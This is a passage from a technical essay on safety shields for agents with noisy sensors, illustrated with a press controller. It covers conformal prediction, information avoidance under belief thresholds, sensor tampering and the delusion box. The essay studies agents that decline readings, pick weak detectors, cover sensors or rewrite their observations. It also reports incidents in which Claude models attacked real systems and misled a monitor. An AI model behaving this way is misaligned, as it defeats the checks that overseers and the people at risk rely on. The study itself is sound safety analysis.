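1. Collect labelled data, meaning observations for which somebody has recorded the true state.
2. For each state and each observation, use the counts to compute a confidence interval for the probability of that observation in that state.
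3. Keep a set of beliefs. After every action and observation, apply Bayes' rule to each belief in the set with each sensor model that the intervals allow.
4. When the agent proposes an action, find the belief in the set that gives the action the lowest probability of being safe. Allow the action if even this probability is at least a threshold β.

A separate shield specifies which actions are safe in each state, and the designer builds it as though the agent could see the state.

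Step 2 uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, which reach at least their stated confidence at any sample size but can be wide. If the press's sensor had missed none of 200 artificial hands, a 95% interval for its miss rate would still extend to 1.8%. With ten misses in 200, the highest belief after one clear reading is 1.01%. A controller with a 1% limit would therefore have to take another reading, although the single estimate of 0.564% would let it start.

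Scarbro and Mangal work through an example with two states that never change. The agent's current beliefs give state 1 a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. It then receives an observation whose probability is between 0.65 and 0.95 in state 1 and between 0.10 and 0.50 in state 2. There is only one other possible observation, with its own intervals, and since the two probabilities must add up to one, these narrow the ranges to 0.7–0.9 and 0.2–0.4. The lowest new probability of state 1 comes from the lowest old one and the least favourable sensor model:

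(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 7/13 ≈ 0.538

The highest comes from the opposite choices:

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 27/31 ≈ 0.871

If an action is safe only in state 1, its score is 7/13. A threshold of 0.5 allows it and a threshold of 0.6 blocks it, although most of the range lies above 0.6.

With more states, the exact set of beliefs soon becomes unmanageable, because every update can multiply the number of extreme cases. Scarbro and Mangal therefore store only a lower and an upper limit for the probability of each state. They compute these limits by linear programming, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. Bayes' rule isn't linear, because it multiplies two unknowns and divides by a total. They therefore replace each product with linear inequalities that every true product satisfies, and rescale the variables to remove the division. The resulting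 limits always enclose the exact set and usually some extra beliefs, so the shield may block an acceptable action, but it never allows one that the exact test would block.

They also let the sensor model change from step to step, as long as it stays inside the intervals. This doesn't cover the gloves, because the sensor misses gloved hands 100% of the time and the interval ends at 9%. After two clear readings, the worst belief in the set gives a hand a probability of 0.09%, and the true risk is still six times higher. To cover gloved hands, the designer would have to think of them in advance, split "hand inside" into "bare hand inside" and "gloved hand inside", and run trials with each.

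### A guarantee in two layers

The guarantee for this shield contains one probability inside another. The outer one is the probability, at least λ, that the designer's sample produces intervals that all contain the true sensor probabilities. Because all the intervals have to be right together, each one needs a much smaller chance of error. A model with 16 states and 16 observations has 256 intervals, so keeping the sum of their error probabilities to 5% leaves about 0.02% for each. This calculation is cautious because several intervals can be wrong at once, and the sum counts those cases more than once.

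The inner probability is about the run. If all the intervals are right and the agent starts in the safe set, it stays there for H steps with probability at least

(βγ)ᴴ

Here γ is the lowest probability that an action allowed by the underlying shield keeps the system in the safe set. At each step, the agent's action is safe in the true state with probability at least β, and a safe action keeps the system in the safe set with probability at least γ. The proof combines these bounds across steps.

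This bound falls quickly as the number of steps grows. In all of Scarbro and Mangal's test problems γ is 1, so a threshold β of 95% guarantees only a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of avoiding failure over 20 steps, and 28% over 25. A 36% guarantee is very weak evidence that a system is safe enough to use. To guarantee 99% over 20 steps, β would have to be 99.95%. The actual results at a threshold of 95% were better than the bound, with 66% of runs avoiding failure in the 20-step problem and 94% in the 25-step problem. The bound is low because it assumes the worst allowed risk at every step, and an agent is rarely that close to the limit throughout.

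### Which shield works where

Scarbro and Mangal compared five shields on four simulated tasks. In TaxiNet, a plane has to follow the centre line while taxiing. The model has 16 states and 16 observations, and its errors come from a real vision system. Obstacle is a grid with cells to avoid, where 50 states produce only three observations. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and the model has 82 states and 82 observations. The version of Refuel they used has 344 states and 29 observations, and it hides whether the vehicle has crashed or still has fuel.

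The memoryless shield uses only the latest observation. The single-belief shield keeps one belief, computed from the best estimate of each sensor probability. The interval shield works as described above, and the sampled shield approximates it by tracking 500 beliefs drawn from within the intervals. The fifth is the support-based shield of Carr, Junges and colleagues, which ignores probabilities and tracks only which states are possible.

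A controller trained by trial and error proposed the actions. If the shield blocked an action, the simulation substituted a random permitted one. If the shield permitted no action, the run counted as stuck. Each condition had 200 runs. For the shields that use a threshold, the first table gives the result at whichever of nine thresholds produced the fewest failures. Each entry shows the percentage of runs that failed, then the percentage that got stuck.

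| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 97.5 |
| Single-belief | 35.5 / 15.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 84 |
| Interval | 25.5 / 21.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | too slow | too slow |
| Sampled | 26.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Support-based | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | too large |

The second table shows the percentage of runs that finished safely, at the threshold that made this figure highest.

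| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 36 | 9.5 | 98.5 | 97 |
| Single-belief | 63 | 42 | 98.5 | 62 |
| Interval | 53 | 31 | too slow | too slow |
| Sampled | 60 | 32.5 | 99.5 | 18.5 |
| Support-based | 0 | 0 | 98.5 | too large |

On CartPole the choice of shield hardly matters, because one observation nearly identifies the state. On TaxiNet and Obstacle, the interval shield has the fewest failures of any shield that lets a useful number of runs finish, but more runs finish with the single-belief shield. The support-based shield blocks nearly everything on both. On TaxiNet it cannot guarantee safety from any set of possible states, because the camera's errors always leave some states that need opposite corrections. It also failed in 9% of the TaxiNet runs, although it rules out failure within its own model. One possible reason is that Scarbro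 and Mangal computed this shield from their best estimates of the sensor probabilities, which treat an error that never appears in the data as impossible.

Surprisingly, the shield with no memory does best on Refuel. At a low threshold it finishes 97% of runs with 3% failures, while shields with more memory become so conservative that the agent gets stuck. The trained controller could solve the original version of this task almost perfectly by itself, so the memoryless shield may do well because it rarely interferes. The single-belief shield is better if the aim is no failures at all, but it then finishes only 16% of runs.

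The interval shield's lead on TaxiNet is less certain than the first table suggests. It failed in 25.5% of runs at a threshold of 90% and in 34% at 95%, although the stricter threshold should be safer. The table gives only the lower figure because it reports each shield's best result out of nine. The results are noisy, so this selection effect makes every shield look somewhat safer than it is. In another series of TaxiNet runs, with sensor probabilities chosen to cause as many failures as possible, the lowest failure rates were 27% for the interval shield and 29.5% for the single-belief shield. The single-belief shield also finished 70% of those runs, compared with 53.5% for the interval shield.

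The interval shield is also slower, taking 83 milliseconds per decision on TaxiNet compared with about 9 microseconds for the single-belief shield. For most systems of this kind, it seems sensible to use the single-belief shield by default and the interval shield only for small models where sensor data are scarce and a failure is much worse than a stoppage.

None of these runs included anything like the gloves. Even when Scarbro and Mangal chose the sensor probabilities to do the most damage, they kept those probabilities inside the intervals. The experiments therefore show how shields perform under errors that the designer has allowed for.

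### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* requires no model of how the sensor produces its readings. It turns a single estimate into a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, called the coverage. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) summarises the standard method, which works as follows for a camera that estimates a plane's position.

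1. Choose a score that measures how badly a position fits an image, according to the vision system.
2. Take n labelled images that the designer has not used for training, and record the score of the true position in each.
3. Sort these scores. For a coverage of 1 − α, the threshold is the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 99 images and 90% coverage, it is the 90th.
4. For a new image, include every position whose score is at or below the threshold.

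The proof is by counting. The true position in the new image also has a score, making 100 in total. If the new image is of the same kind as the others, that score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. If it is, the true position is in the set.

"Of the same kind" here means *exchangeable*. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines items as exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered. If the old images come from sunny mornings and the new one from a foggy night, the new score is more likely to be among the highest, and the counting argument fails.

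*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses these sets to build a shield for the taxiing problem. The vision system outputs a set of positions, and the shield permits an action only if it is safe enough in all of them. This resembles the knowledge requirement, except that the set may leave out the true state in a fraction α of cases. The designer doesn't have to decide what is strictly possible or model how a position on the taxiway turns into an image.

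They would like to prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, an action the shield permits is acceptable in the true state. They explain that they can't because the labelled images come from an agent that moves at random without a shield, and a shielded agent would spend its time in different positions. They suggest collecting new images with the shielded agent, recalibrating and repeating, but leave this for future work.

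The shield also selects which images the agent acts on, so coverage on those images can be below average even when the images match the calibration data. Large sets tend to contain positions that need opposite corrections, so the agent mostly gets stuck on large sets and acts on small ones. If coverage is 95% over all images and the agent acts on half of them, as many as 10% of its actions could rest on a set that omits the true position. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) reports a gap of this kind for language models answering questions in changed conditions, where coverage was 76% overall but 47% among selected questions on which the models were less confident.

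Scarbro and Mangal later compared this shield with theirs on simulated taxiing data. With 99.5% coverage, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%. The interval shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%, and the single-belief shield in 47% and 15%. With 95% coverage, the conformal shield never got stuck but failed in 75% of runs. Its best rate of safe completion was 25%, against 38% for the single-belief shield and 22% for the interval shield. (Their stated error ranges for the belief-based shields fit 100 runs per condition, not the 200 that they report, so small differences mean little.)

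The poor results at 95% are less surprising given that, if errors were independent, 20 successive sets would all contain the true position in only 36% of runs. The conformal shield also treats each image separately, so it can't use an earlier image to rule out a position that the current one leaves open. The comparison assumes that the data are exchangeable and does not test what happens when they aren't.

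### What changes when the policy changes

Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two ways that conditions in use can differ from conditions in testing. In a *control-based shift*, a new policy takes the agent to different states, but the sensor behaves as before in each state. In a *deployment shift*, the sensor's behaviour within a state changes, for example because its lens has aged. Intervals for each state remain valid under a control-based shift, but under a deployment shift they hold only if the sensor's new behaviour still falls within them. Conformal coverage is an average over states, so a control-based shift alone can invalidate it.

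Suppose a new policy runs the press faster, leaving the operators less time, and a hand is now inside in half of all cycles. The sensor still misses 5% of hands and gives a false alarm in 2% of empty cycles. The share of correct readings falls only from 97.7% to 96.5%, but the probability of a hand after one clear reading rises from 0.564% to 4.9%. A controller given the new frequency of hands will calculate this probability correctly without any new sensor tests. One still set to 10% will underestimate it by a factor of more than eight, even though its sensor model is perfect. The interval shield has the same weakness, because Scarbro and Mangal assume the designer knows exactly how the system moves from state to state.

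The surroundings often react to the agent, so improving its policy makes the test data out of date. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues consider a car that keeps a safety margin around a pedestrian's predicted path. The designer sets the margin by recording how far pedestrians stray from the prediction. But pedestrians who cross in front of a slow car behave differently when it accelerates. With a smaller margin, the car plans to drive faster, which changes how pedestrians walk and therefore the margin the car needs.

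They break the circle with small steps. The car begins with a margin that is wide enough to be safe, perhaps two metres, and the designer records what pedestrians do. Conformal prediction then gives a margin q that is valid for the current plan π. Before switching to a new plan π′, the designer calculates how far the switch could move a pedestrian, and enlarges the margin to

q + C · ‖π′ − π‖

where ‖π′ − π‖ is the largest change in the car's controls at any moment and C limits how strongly pedestrians respond. If q is 1.2 metres and the response can be at most 0.3, the new plan needs a margin of 1.5 metres. The designer then collects new data and repeats the process. Under further conditions, the margins and plans provably settle down.

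This guarantee covers every version of the plan, but the designer has to choose C by assuming a limit on how sharply people react to a car. If somebody panics and runs, the proof no longer applies. Conformal prediction was meant to make a model of pedestrians unnecessary, but C is still a partial model of them, reduced to a single number.

Other recent work starts from the same premise. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) states that a threshold calibrated under one policy is valid only for that policy, and likewise adds an offset for the next one. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) begins with a policy that is already safe and reweights the old data to match the new policy. Any such correction requires comparing the old and new distributions, which the paper acknowledges is difficult in practice for high-dimensional data. *Conformal Prediction at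 Performative Equilibrium* (2026) seeks coverage at the point where repeated retraining has stabilised the system. That may be too late for a safety requirement, because violations before that point also count.

### Good evidence and a wrong belief

All these methods assume that the agent updates its belief correctly on the evidence it receives. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which this assumption is doubtful. Its Claude models had entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. Their instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The hidden state was whether the systems were real, and the models received plenty of evidence about it. For the most serious incident, Anthropic later showed the systems' outputs one at a time to separate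 copies of the same model, which classed 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly classed only about 1% that way. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Anthropic asked the copies directly, while the original had to raise the question unprompted. A rule that permitted attacks only when the model believed it was in a simulation would not have helped, since the model repeatedly stated that belief. When Anthropic ran one of its newer monitoring systems on the record of the incident, the model's reasoning misled the monitor too. It is also unclear how much the stated belief mattered. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention the possibility but barely changed what it did, and only an explicit statement that they were real mostly stopped it. AISI, the British government's AI Security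 Institute, reports similar uncertainty about how far an agent in a separate incident believed that it was in a fictional test. The investigators had to infer these agents' beliefs from what they wrote and did, whereas a press controller stores its belief as a number that an inspector can read.

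## When a requirement gives the agent a reason not to look

So far, the press controller has taken the readings its designer planned. Many agents decide for themselves when to look. A belief requirement can give such an agent a reason to decline even a free reading, because the reading might push the agent's belief over the threshold. *Information avoidance* means declining free information because it could trigger an unwelcome obligation.

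### Why free information normally cannot hurt

An agent that simply minimises its own expected loss never has this motive. Pozzi, Malings and Minca (2020), in *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints*, give a proof that also works for the press. Suppose again that a crushed hand costs the controller as much as 100 parts, and that no rule restricts it. If a hand is inside with probability p, skipping the cycle loses one part and starting loses 100p parts on average. The controller picks whichever is smaller, so its expected loss is

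l(p) = min(1, 100p)

This function rises in a straight line until p is 1% and is flat from there on. Like any minimum of straight lines, it is *concave*, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph never goes above the graph. (If the agent counts gains instead of losses, the graph is upside down and the function is convex.)

1. Before a reading, the agent doesn't know what its new belief will be, but the possible new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average out to the present one. After one clear reading, the controller's belief in a hand is 0.564%. A second reading lowers it to 0.029% with probability 97.5% and raises it to 21% with probability 2.5%, and the average of these is 0.564%.
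2. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function over several points is never greater than its value at the average point.
3. The expected loss after the reading is therefore never greater than the loss without it.

In this case, the second reading reduces the controller's expected loss from 0.564 to 0.053 parts, a drop of about half a part.

The same paper gives another proof, which needs no calculus. With two possible readings and two actions, the controller has four plans: always start, never start, start only on "clear", or start only on "occupied". The first two were available without the reading. Looking adds plans and removes none, so the best available plan is at least as good as before. An individual reading can still mislead the agent, and an agent with a wrong sensor model may do worse on average by looking.

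### The jump at the threshold

Now suppose the controller cares only about output and may start only if the probability of a hand is at most 1%. Each cycle leaves time for two readings without reducing output. The controller's loss is 0 if its belief is at most 1%, and 1 otherwise. This jump at the threshold means the loss function is no longer concave, so Jensen's inequality does not apply.

After one clear reading, the controller is allowed to start. A second reading would stop it 2.5% of the time and couldn't give it any permission it doesn't already have, so it doesn't take one. The risk per stroke therefore stays at 0.564%, about 20 times the risk after a second clear reading, even though the controller has followed the rule throughout.

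A stricter threshold doesn't remove the problem. At 0.1%, the controller needs two "clear" readings, but it would then refuse a third even if it had time, because an "occupied" reading would raise its estimated probability of occupancy to 1.4%.

A controller that cares about injuries can still behave this way. It declines the second reading if it would rather start than skip at a 21% chance of a hand, which is true if it values a hand at less than 4.7 parts. A controller that values a hand at 20 parts also disagrees with the 1% threshold, but it would take the reading because it would want to stop on an "occupied" anyway. A controller therefore avoids the reading only if it disagrees with the requirement about whether to start at the belief the reading might produce.

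Pozzi and colleagues explain why adjusting the agent's losses can't restore the theorem. A rule against an action in a particular state is equivalent to an infinite loss for that action in that state, and the proof covers any table of losses. But no such table can express a rule that depends on the agent's belief. Such a rule is like a team of police officers who turn up when the probability gets too high. Looking then also changes how the police will act, and the agent can't undo this by ignoring what it saw.

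The jump also makes some information far too valuable. Suppose the controller's belief is 1.01%, and a nearly useless reading would lower it to 1% with probability 98% and raise it to 1.5% otherwise. The controller would give up almost a whole part for this reading, since it would probably turn a forbidden stroke into a permitted one. Pozzi and colleagues call this *information overvaluation*. In their example, the owner of a structure would choose to repair it when the probability of failure exceeds a third, but the law requires a repair above 10%. When the probability is just below 10%, the owner would pay up to 14% of the repair cost to prevent an inspection. When it is just above 10%, the owner would pay up to 56% to get one.

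The law can create the same motive without a numerical threshold. Pozzi and colleagues point out that recklessness, which involves knowing about a risk, usually carries heavier penalties than negligence, so an agent may prefer not to know. They also cite Rayner's account of an environmental clean-up project that took few field samples, to reduce the chance of contradicting a computer model that predicted success.

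### A component that needs repair

The press controller faces a new decision in every cycle, but damage to a bridge or a turbine builds up. *Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints* (Li and Pozzi, 2021) models a component that is intact, damaged or failed. At each step, an intact component becomes damaged with probability 4%, and a damaged one fails with probability 12%. Everyone notices a failure at once, but only an extra, noisy sensor can help tell a damaged component from an intact one. The owner must share all readings with the regulator.

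A failure costs 1. A repair costs the owner 0.5, but the regulator puts its cost to society at 0.25. The regulator therefore requires a repair when the probability of damage exceeds 35%, while an unconstrained owner would wait until it reached about 60%.

Just below 35%, a single extra reading is worth about −0.08 to the owner, assuming no more follow. The owner would therefore pay about 8% of the cost of a failure, or 16% of the cost of a repair, to avoid receiving it. A permanent sensor is worth −0.16 on average, a loss of about a third of the cost of a repair.

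Their account of the computation makes this more worrying. As long as nobody uses the extra sensor and no failure occurs, the probability of damage rises towards one third, which is below the 35% threshold, and levels off. This happens because a component that has lasted so long is less likely to be damaged than its age alone would suggest. An owner who starts below the threshold and never uses the sensor can therefore comply fully with a rule meant to prevent failures without ever repairing a component before it fails.

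Li and Pozzi also try a flexible rule that sets the threshold according to the sensor. An owner who will keep getting readings can wait for more evidence, so the best threshold for society is higher.

| Extra sensor | Noise (standard deviation) | Repair threshold |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 35% |
| poor | 3 | 44% |
| better | 1 | 52% |

Avoidance is weaker under the flexible rule, because an owner with a good sensor gets a threshold closer to the 60% the owner prefers. This works like a reward for looking, and it leaves society no worse off, since each threshold is the best one for the information available. But the rule still has a jump wherever owner and regulator disagree. Li and Pozzi show that whenever the loss function is not concave, information from some two-outcome alarm has negative value at some belief.

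### Choosing a sensor that passes

An agent that selects its own sensor can do more than decline readings. Suppose the press's owner may install any detector before production starts and wants as many strokes as the 1% threshold allows. With a perfect detector, the press starts in the 90% of cycles when no hand is present.

A worse detector can allow the press to start more often. Suppose it never gives a false alarm but misses 9.1% of hands. If 100 of 1,000 cycles have a hand present, the detector reads "clear" in all 900 empty cycles and in 9.1 of the cycles with a hand. The probability of a hand after a "clear" is then 9.1/909.1, or 1%, which is just low enough for the press to start. The press may therefore start in 90.9% of cycles, and the 9.1 starts beyond the 900 empty cycles are all on hands.

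No detector can permit more strokes. At least 99% of the permitted strokes must be in empty cycles, and there are only 900 of those, so the total can't exceed 900/0.99, or 909.1. The owner also can't choose a detector that nearly always makes a hand look unlikely, because the beliefs it produces must still average 10%. Economists call a spread of beliefs that meets this condition "Bayes-plausible", a term used in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024). The owner's detector meets the condition by producing a belief of exactly 1% in most cycles and certainty of a hand in the rest.

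Economists study this kind of choice as *Bayesian persuasion*. In the standard example, from Kamenica and Gentzkow, a prosecutor decides what investigation to run and must report the result honestly to a judge, who convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. If 30% of defendants are guilty, the investigation that maximizes convictions gets 60% of defendants convicted, half of them innocent, even though the judge reasons correctly. In the press example, the threshold plays the judge's role and the owner plays the prosecutor's. The same method solves both problems. For the press, one plots 1 for beliefs up to 1%, where it may start, and 0 for higher beliefs, then draws the lowest concave curve that covers this graph. The curve's height at the starting belief of 10% is the best achievable result, 0.909.

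The detector's specification is accurate and the controller's beliefs are correct, so this differs from altering an existing sensor.

### Blau's dilemma

Operations researchers argued about negative values of information in the 1970s and 1980s. Their subject was *chance-constrained programming*, which looks for the best plan under which a constraint holds with at least a given probability. Blau's *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (1974) presented an example with what it called an apparent dilemma:

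0 > EVSI > EVPI

EVSI is the expected value of sample information, such as one noisy reading, and EVPI is the expected value of perfect information. Both are negative in the example, and EVPI is more negative.

The press can reproduce this ordering. After one clear reading, a controller whose objective counts strokes would lose 0.56% of them if it used a perfect second sensor, because that sensor would stop the press whenever a hand is inside. It would lose only 0.28% with a sensor that gives no false alarms but misses half the hands.

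Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, disputed the framing and complained that Blau had only sketched the wider objections drawn from it. Hogan, Morris and Thompson, in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981), then criticized the whole method as "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". Charnes and Cooper replied in 1983 that their critics' example was itself in error.

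Jagannathan's *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985) tried to return the problem to ordinary decision theory by giving the decision-maker a utility function. In that version, information does not have negative value. LaValle's *On information-augmented chance-constrained programs* (1986) compared the best achievable results under different information structures. In a 1987 response, LaValle objected that Jagannathan's utility problem was not equivalent to the constrained one, so Blau's example still stood. Jagannathan replied with a counterexample and said that LaValle had relied on a wrongly stated result. Nau's *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987) then used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

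LaValle's objection is right, at least for the press. Two rules can permit the same actions but differ in whether they give the controller a reason to take another reading. In a single cycle, a 1% threshold and a penalty of 100 parts permit the same strokes, but the second reading is worth +0.51 parts to a controller subject to the penalty and −0.025 parts to one that maximizes output within the threshold.

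The timing of the constraint also matters. *Some Special P-Models in Chance-Constrained Programming* (1967) treated "total" and "conditional" probability constraints as separate models. A total constraint works like a run-level bound. The press's threshold is a conditional constraint, and the negative values appear because the belief must satisfy it again after every new reading.

### Bounding the whole policy

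This suggests a remedy, which is to bound the probability of a violation under the whole policy and fix that bound before the run. The argument about plans then applies to policies too. For any policy that skips the second reading, there is another policy that takes the reading and ignores it. Taking a reading does not move the hand, so both policies make the same strokes and have the same probability of a violation, and if the first is allowed, so is the second. The best allowed policy with the reading is therefore at least as productive as the best one without it.

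Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, makes the corresponding point for a decision-maker who has only a set of plausible probability distributions. Information can have negative value only if policies that ignore it are excluded. Iskandar also notes that an observation sometimes widens a set of beliefs. A shield that tracks such a set and tests the worst belief after each reading might therefore block an action that it would have allowed without the reading.

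The drawback of this remedy is that a controller allowed to ignore a reading is also allowed to start a stroke when the reading is "occupied". With a perfect detector and a bound of 1% per stroke, an output-maximising controller could reach the same 909 strokes as before by knowingly starting nine of them with a hand in the way. It no longer has a reason to choose the worse detector, but the number of injuries is the same.

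The bound must also stay fixed. Reapplying it after every reading would prevent such deliberate violations, but it would also turn the bound back into a conditional constraint and restore the motive to avoid information. One compromise combines a strict bound on the whole policy with a loose limit on belief, such as never starting a stroke when a hand is more likely than not to be present. After one clear reading, a single "occupied" raises the probability of a hand to only 21%, so the second reading can't rule out a stroke. The bound still forces the controller to take the first reading, since starting without one would put 10% of strokes on a hand. However, an owner who can choose the detector would still gain from a slightly less sensitive one, because the loose limit forbids strokes on a detected hand.

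### Compulsory sensing and a price on risk

A regulator can also require the agent to look. *Institutions Promoting or Countering Deliberate Ignorance* (Teichman et al.) mentions compulsory data collection among the policies available when ignorance is undesirable. For the press, the rule would require two readings in every cycle and allow a start only if the belief after both is at most 1%.

Alternatively, the regulator can penalize the agent for the risk. Pozzi and colleagues propose penalties and subsidies that make the agent's losses proportional to society's. The threshold is then redundant, and information regains its normal value. The penalty can depend on the outcome, such as 100 parts for each injury, or on the agent's belief, such as 100 parts times the probability that a hand is present at each stroke. The expected penalty is the same either way if the agent's beliefs are correct,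 and neither version creates a jump at a threshold.

The table gives results per 1,000 cycles for a controller that may take up to two free readings in each cycle. In the first four rows the controller maximises strokes, and in the last it also counts the charge.

| Rule | Strokes | Strokes on a hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1% belief threshold | 887 | 5 |
| 1% bound per stroke on the whole policy | 906 | 9 |
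| 0.1% bound per stroke on the whole policy | 868 | 0.9 |
| 1% belief threshold, two compulsory readings | 865 | 0.25 |
| charge of 100 parts per injury | 865 | 0.25 |

The second row has more injuries than the first, even though its controller uses more information, because that controller takes all the risk the bound allows. A designer who replaces a belief threshold with such a bound therefore has to set the bound at the acceptable level of risk rather than reuse the threshold's value.

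Compulsory sensing does well in the table because somebody has already worked out that two readings are worth taking. The second reading is worth half a part to a controller that values a hand at 100 parts. If each reading took as long as making 0.6 of a part, the second would not be worth taking even for that controller, but the rule would still require it. The rule also needs to specify the sensor. Otherwise the owner could install one whose second reading always repeats the first, or the detector that misses 9.1% of hands. Pozzi and colleagues consider a more flexible version, in which regulators prescribe a formula for the value of information and agents must buy any information that costs less than that value, but they expect it to be controversial.

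Pricing failures addresses both the cost of readings and the choice of sensor. If a controller is charged 100 parts per injury, the detector that misses 9.1% of hands is worth nothing to it, because the charges for nine crushed hands cancel out the value of all 909 strokes. But the price is hard to set, because the regulator has to know the agent's own costs, which the agent has reasons to misreport. In the structure example, a failure costs the owner as much as three repairs and society as much as ten. Pozzi and colleagues calculate a penalty of about four repairs per failure and a 30% subsidy for each repair. The penalties and subsidies are meant to balance, but they do so only if the regulator correctly guesses how many structures are in poor condition. Even then, the owner values an inspection at only 70% of what it is worth to society, so the regulator has to subsidise inspections too.

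A price also lets the agent take any risk it is willing to pay for. The rush order that made a part worth 90 would again justify starting after an "occupied" reading, and a firm close to bankruptcy may ignore a penalty it could never pay. Compulsory sensing is the better choice for a press, because one cheap extra reading prevents most injuries and the regulator can test the detector. Pricing suits bridges and turbines better, because the useful inspections differ between structures and the owner knows more about them than any regulator does.

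## When an objective gives the agent a reason to tamper with its sensors

Compulsory readings protect operators only if the controller cannot spoil them. Suppose the controller can close a shutter that shields the sensor's lens during maintenance, and the sensor reads "clear" whenever the shutter is closed. A controller that maximises strokes under the two-reading rule and its 1% threshold can take one real reading, close the shutter if that reading is "clear", and then take the second. Its belief accounts for the closed shutter, so the second reading leaves it correctly at 0.564%, below the threshold, and the controller may start. Per 1,000 cycles, it makes 887 strokes instead of 865, and strokes on a hand rise from 0.25 to 5.

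*Sensor tampering* means changing how observations depend on the state, beyond the range the designer intended. Declining a reading leaves the sensor as it was, but tampering can make the readings worthless to everyone who relies on them. Whether an agent has a reason to tamper depends largely on whether its objective concerns observations, beliefs or states.

### The covered sensor

An objective over observations depends only on what the sensors report. For example, the controller might earn one point for every stroke that follows a "clear" reading. An objective over beliefs depends on the probabilities the agent computes, and an objective over states depends on where the hand actually was. Requirements can also be over observations, beliefs or states. The table shows the results per 1,000 cycles if the controller takes one reading per cycle and starts whenever the rule allows.

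| The controller may start if… | Shutter open: strokes | On a hand | Shutter closed: strokes | On a hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the reading is "clear" | 887 | 5 | 1,000 | 100 |
| its belief is at most 1%, and its sensor model includes the shutter | 887 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| its belief is at most 1%, and its sensor model omits the shutter | 887 | 5 | 1,000 | 100 |

With the shutter closed, the sensor always reads "clear", whether or not a hand is inside. If the controller models this, it multiplies both weights in Bayes' rule by one, so its belief that a hand is inside stays at 10% and it isn't allowed to start. Otherwise it computes 0.564% as usual, although the true probability is still 10%, about 18 times as high. As with gloved hands, further readings make it more confident that no hand is inside.

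The first rule gives the controller a reason to close the shutter, because closing it gains 113 strokes, 95 of them on hands. Under the third rule the controller makes the same strokes, but it would not plan to close the shutter, since its model predicts that closing it would change nothing. If the controller learns by trial and error, it could still come to close the shutter, because more strokes follow whenever the shutter is closed.

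The second rule removes the motive to close the shutter completely before the only reading, but leaves a motive to close it partway. Suppose a partly closed shutter makes the sensor miss more hands without changing its false alarms. After a "clear" reading, the controller's belief that a hand is present stays within 1% until the miss rate reaches 8.9%. At that point the controller may make 891 strokes, and the four extra strokes are all on hands. The press's owner could make the same gain by choosing a less sensitive detector.

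An objective over states also removes this motive if the controller's model is accurate. With one reading per cycle and a penalty of 100 parts per injury, the controller scores 887 − 500 = 387 parts per 1,000 cycles. With the shutter closed, its best option is never to start, which scores zero. Closing the shutter partway lowers its score by 99 parts for every additional stroke on a hand.

### The delusion box

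Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, consider an agent that can rewrite everything it observes using a *delusion box* placed between it and the rest of its environment. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action and a program that the box applies to the incoming observation. The box passes observations through unchanged until the agent reprograms it. The agents are idealised learners with unlimited computing power that have explored enough to suspect that the box exists.

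Four such agents differ only in what they maximise.

- A reinforcement-learning agent maximises a reward that arrives as part of its observation. It programs the box to show the highest possible reward at every step.
- A goal-seeking agent wants its observations to match a certain pattern as soon as possible. It has the box produce the shortest sequence that matches.
- A prediction-seeking agent wants to predict its next observation correctly, so it has the box produce something predictable.
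- A knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. It does not consistently use the box, because the output of its own program would teach it nothing about the world behind the box.

Suppose the reinforcement learner assigns probability P to the box's existence and can honestly earn an average reward of r per step, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P·r + (1 − P), which assumes the agent earns the maximum if the box doesn't exist. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. If the press controller earns 1 for each stroke after a "clear" reading, r is 0.887, and the controller reprograms its sensor by the time it is 90% sure that it can.

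Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than as theorems, but the reasoning is hard to fault given the assumptions. The knowledge-seeking agent is little help to designers, who usually want an agent to do something other than learn. For example, a knowledge-seeking agent controlling a press would have no reason to avoid crushing someone's hand.

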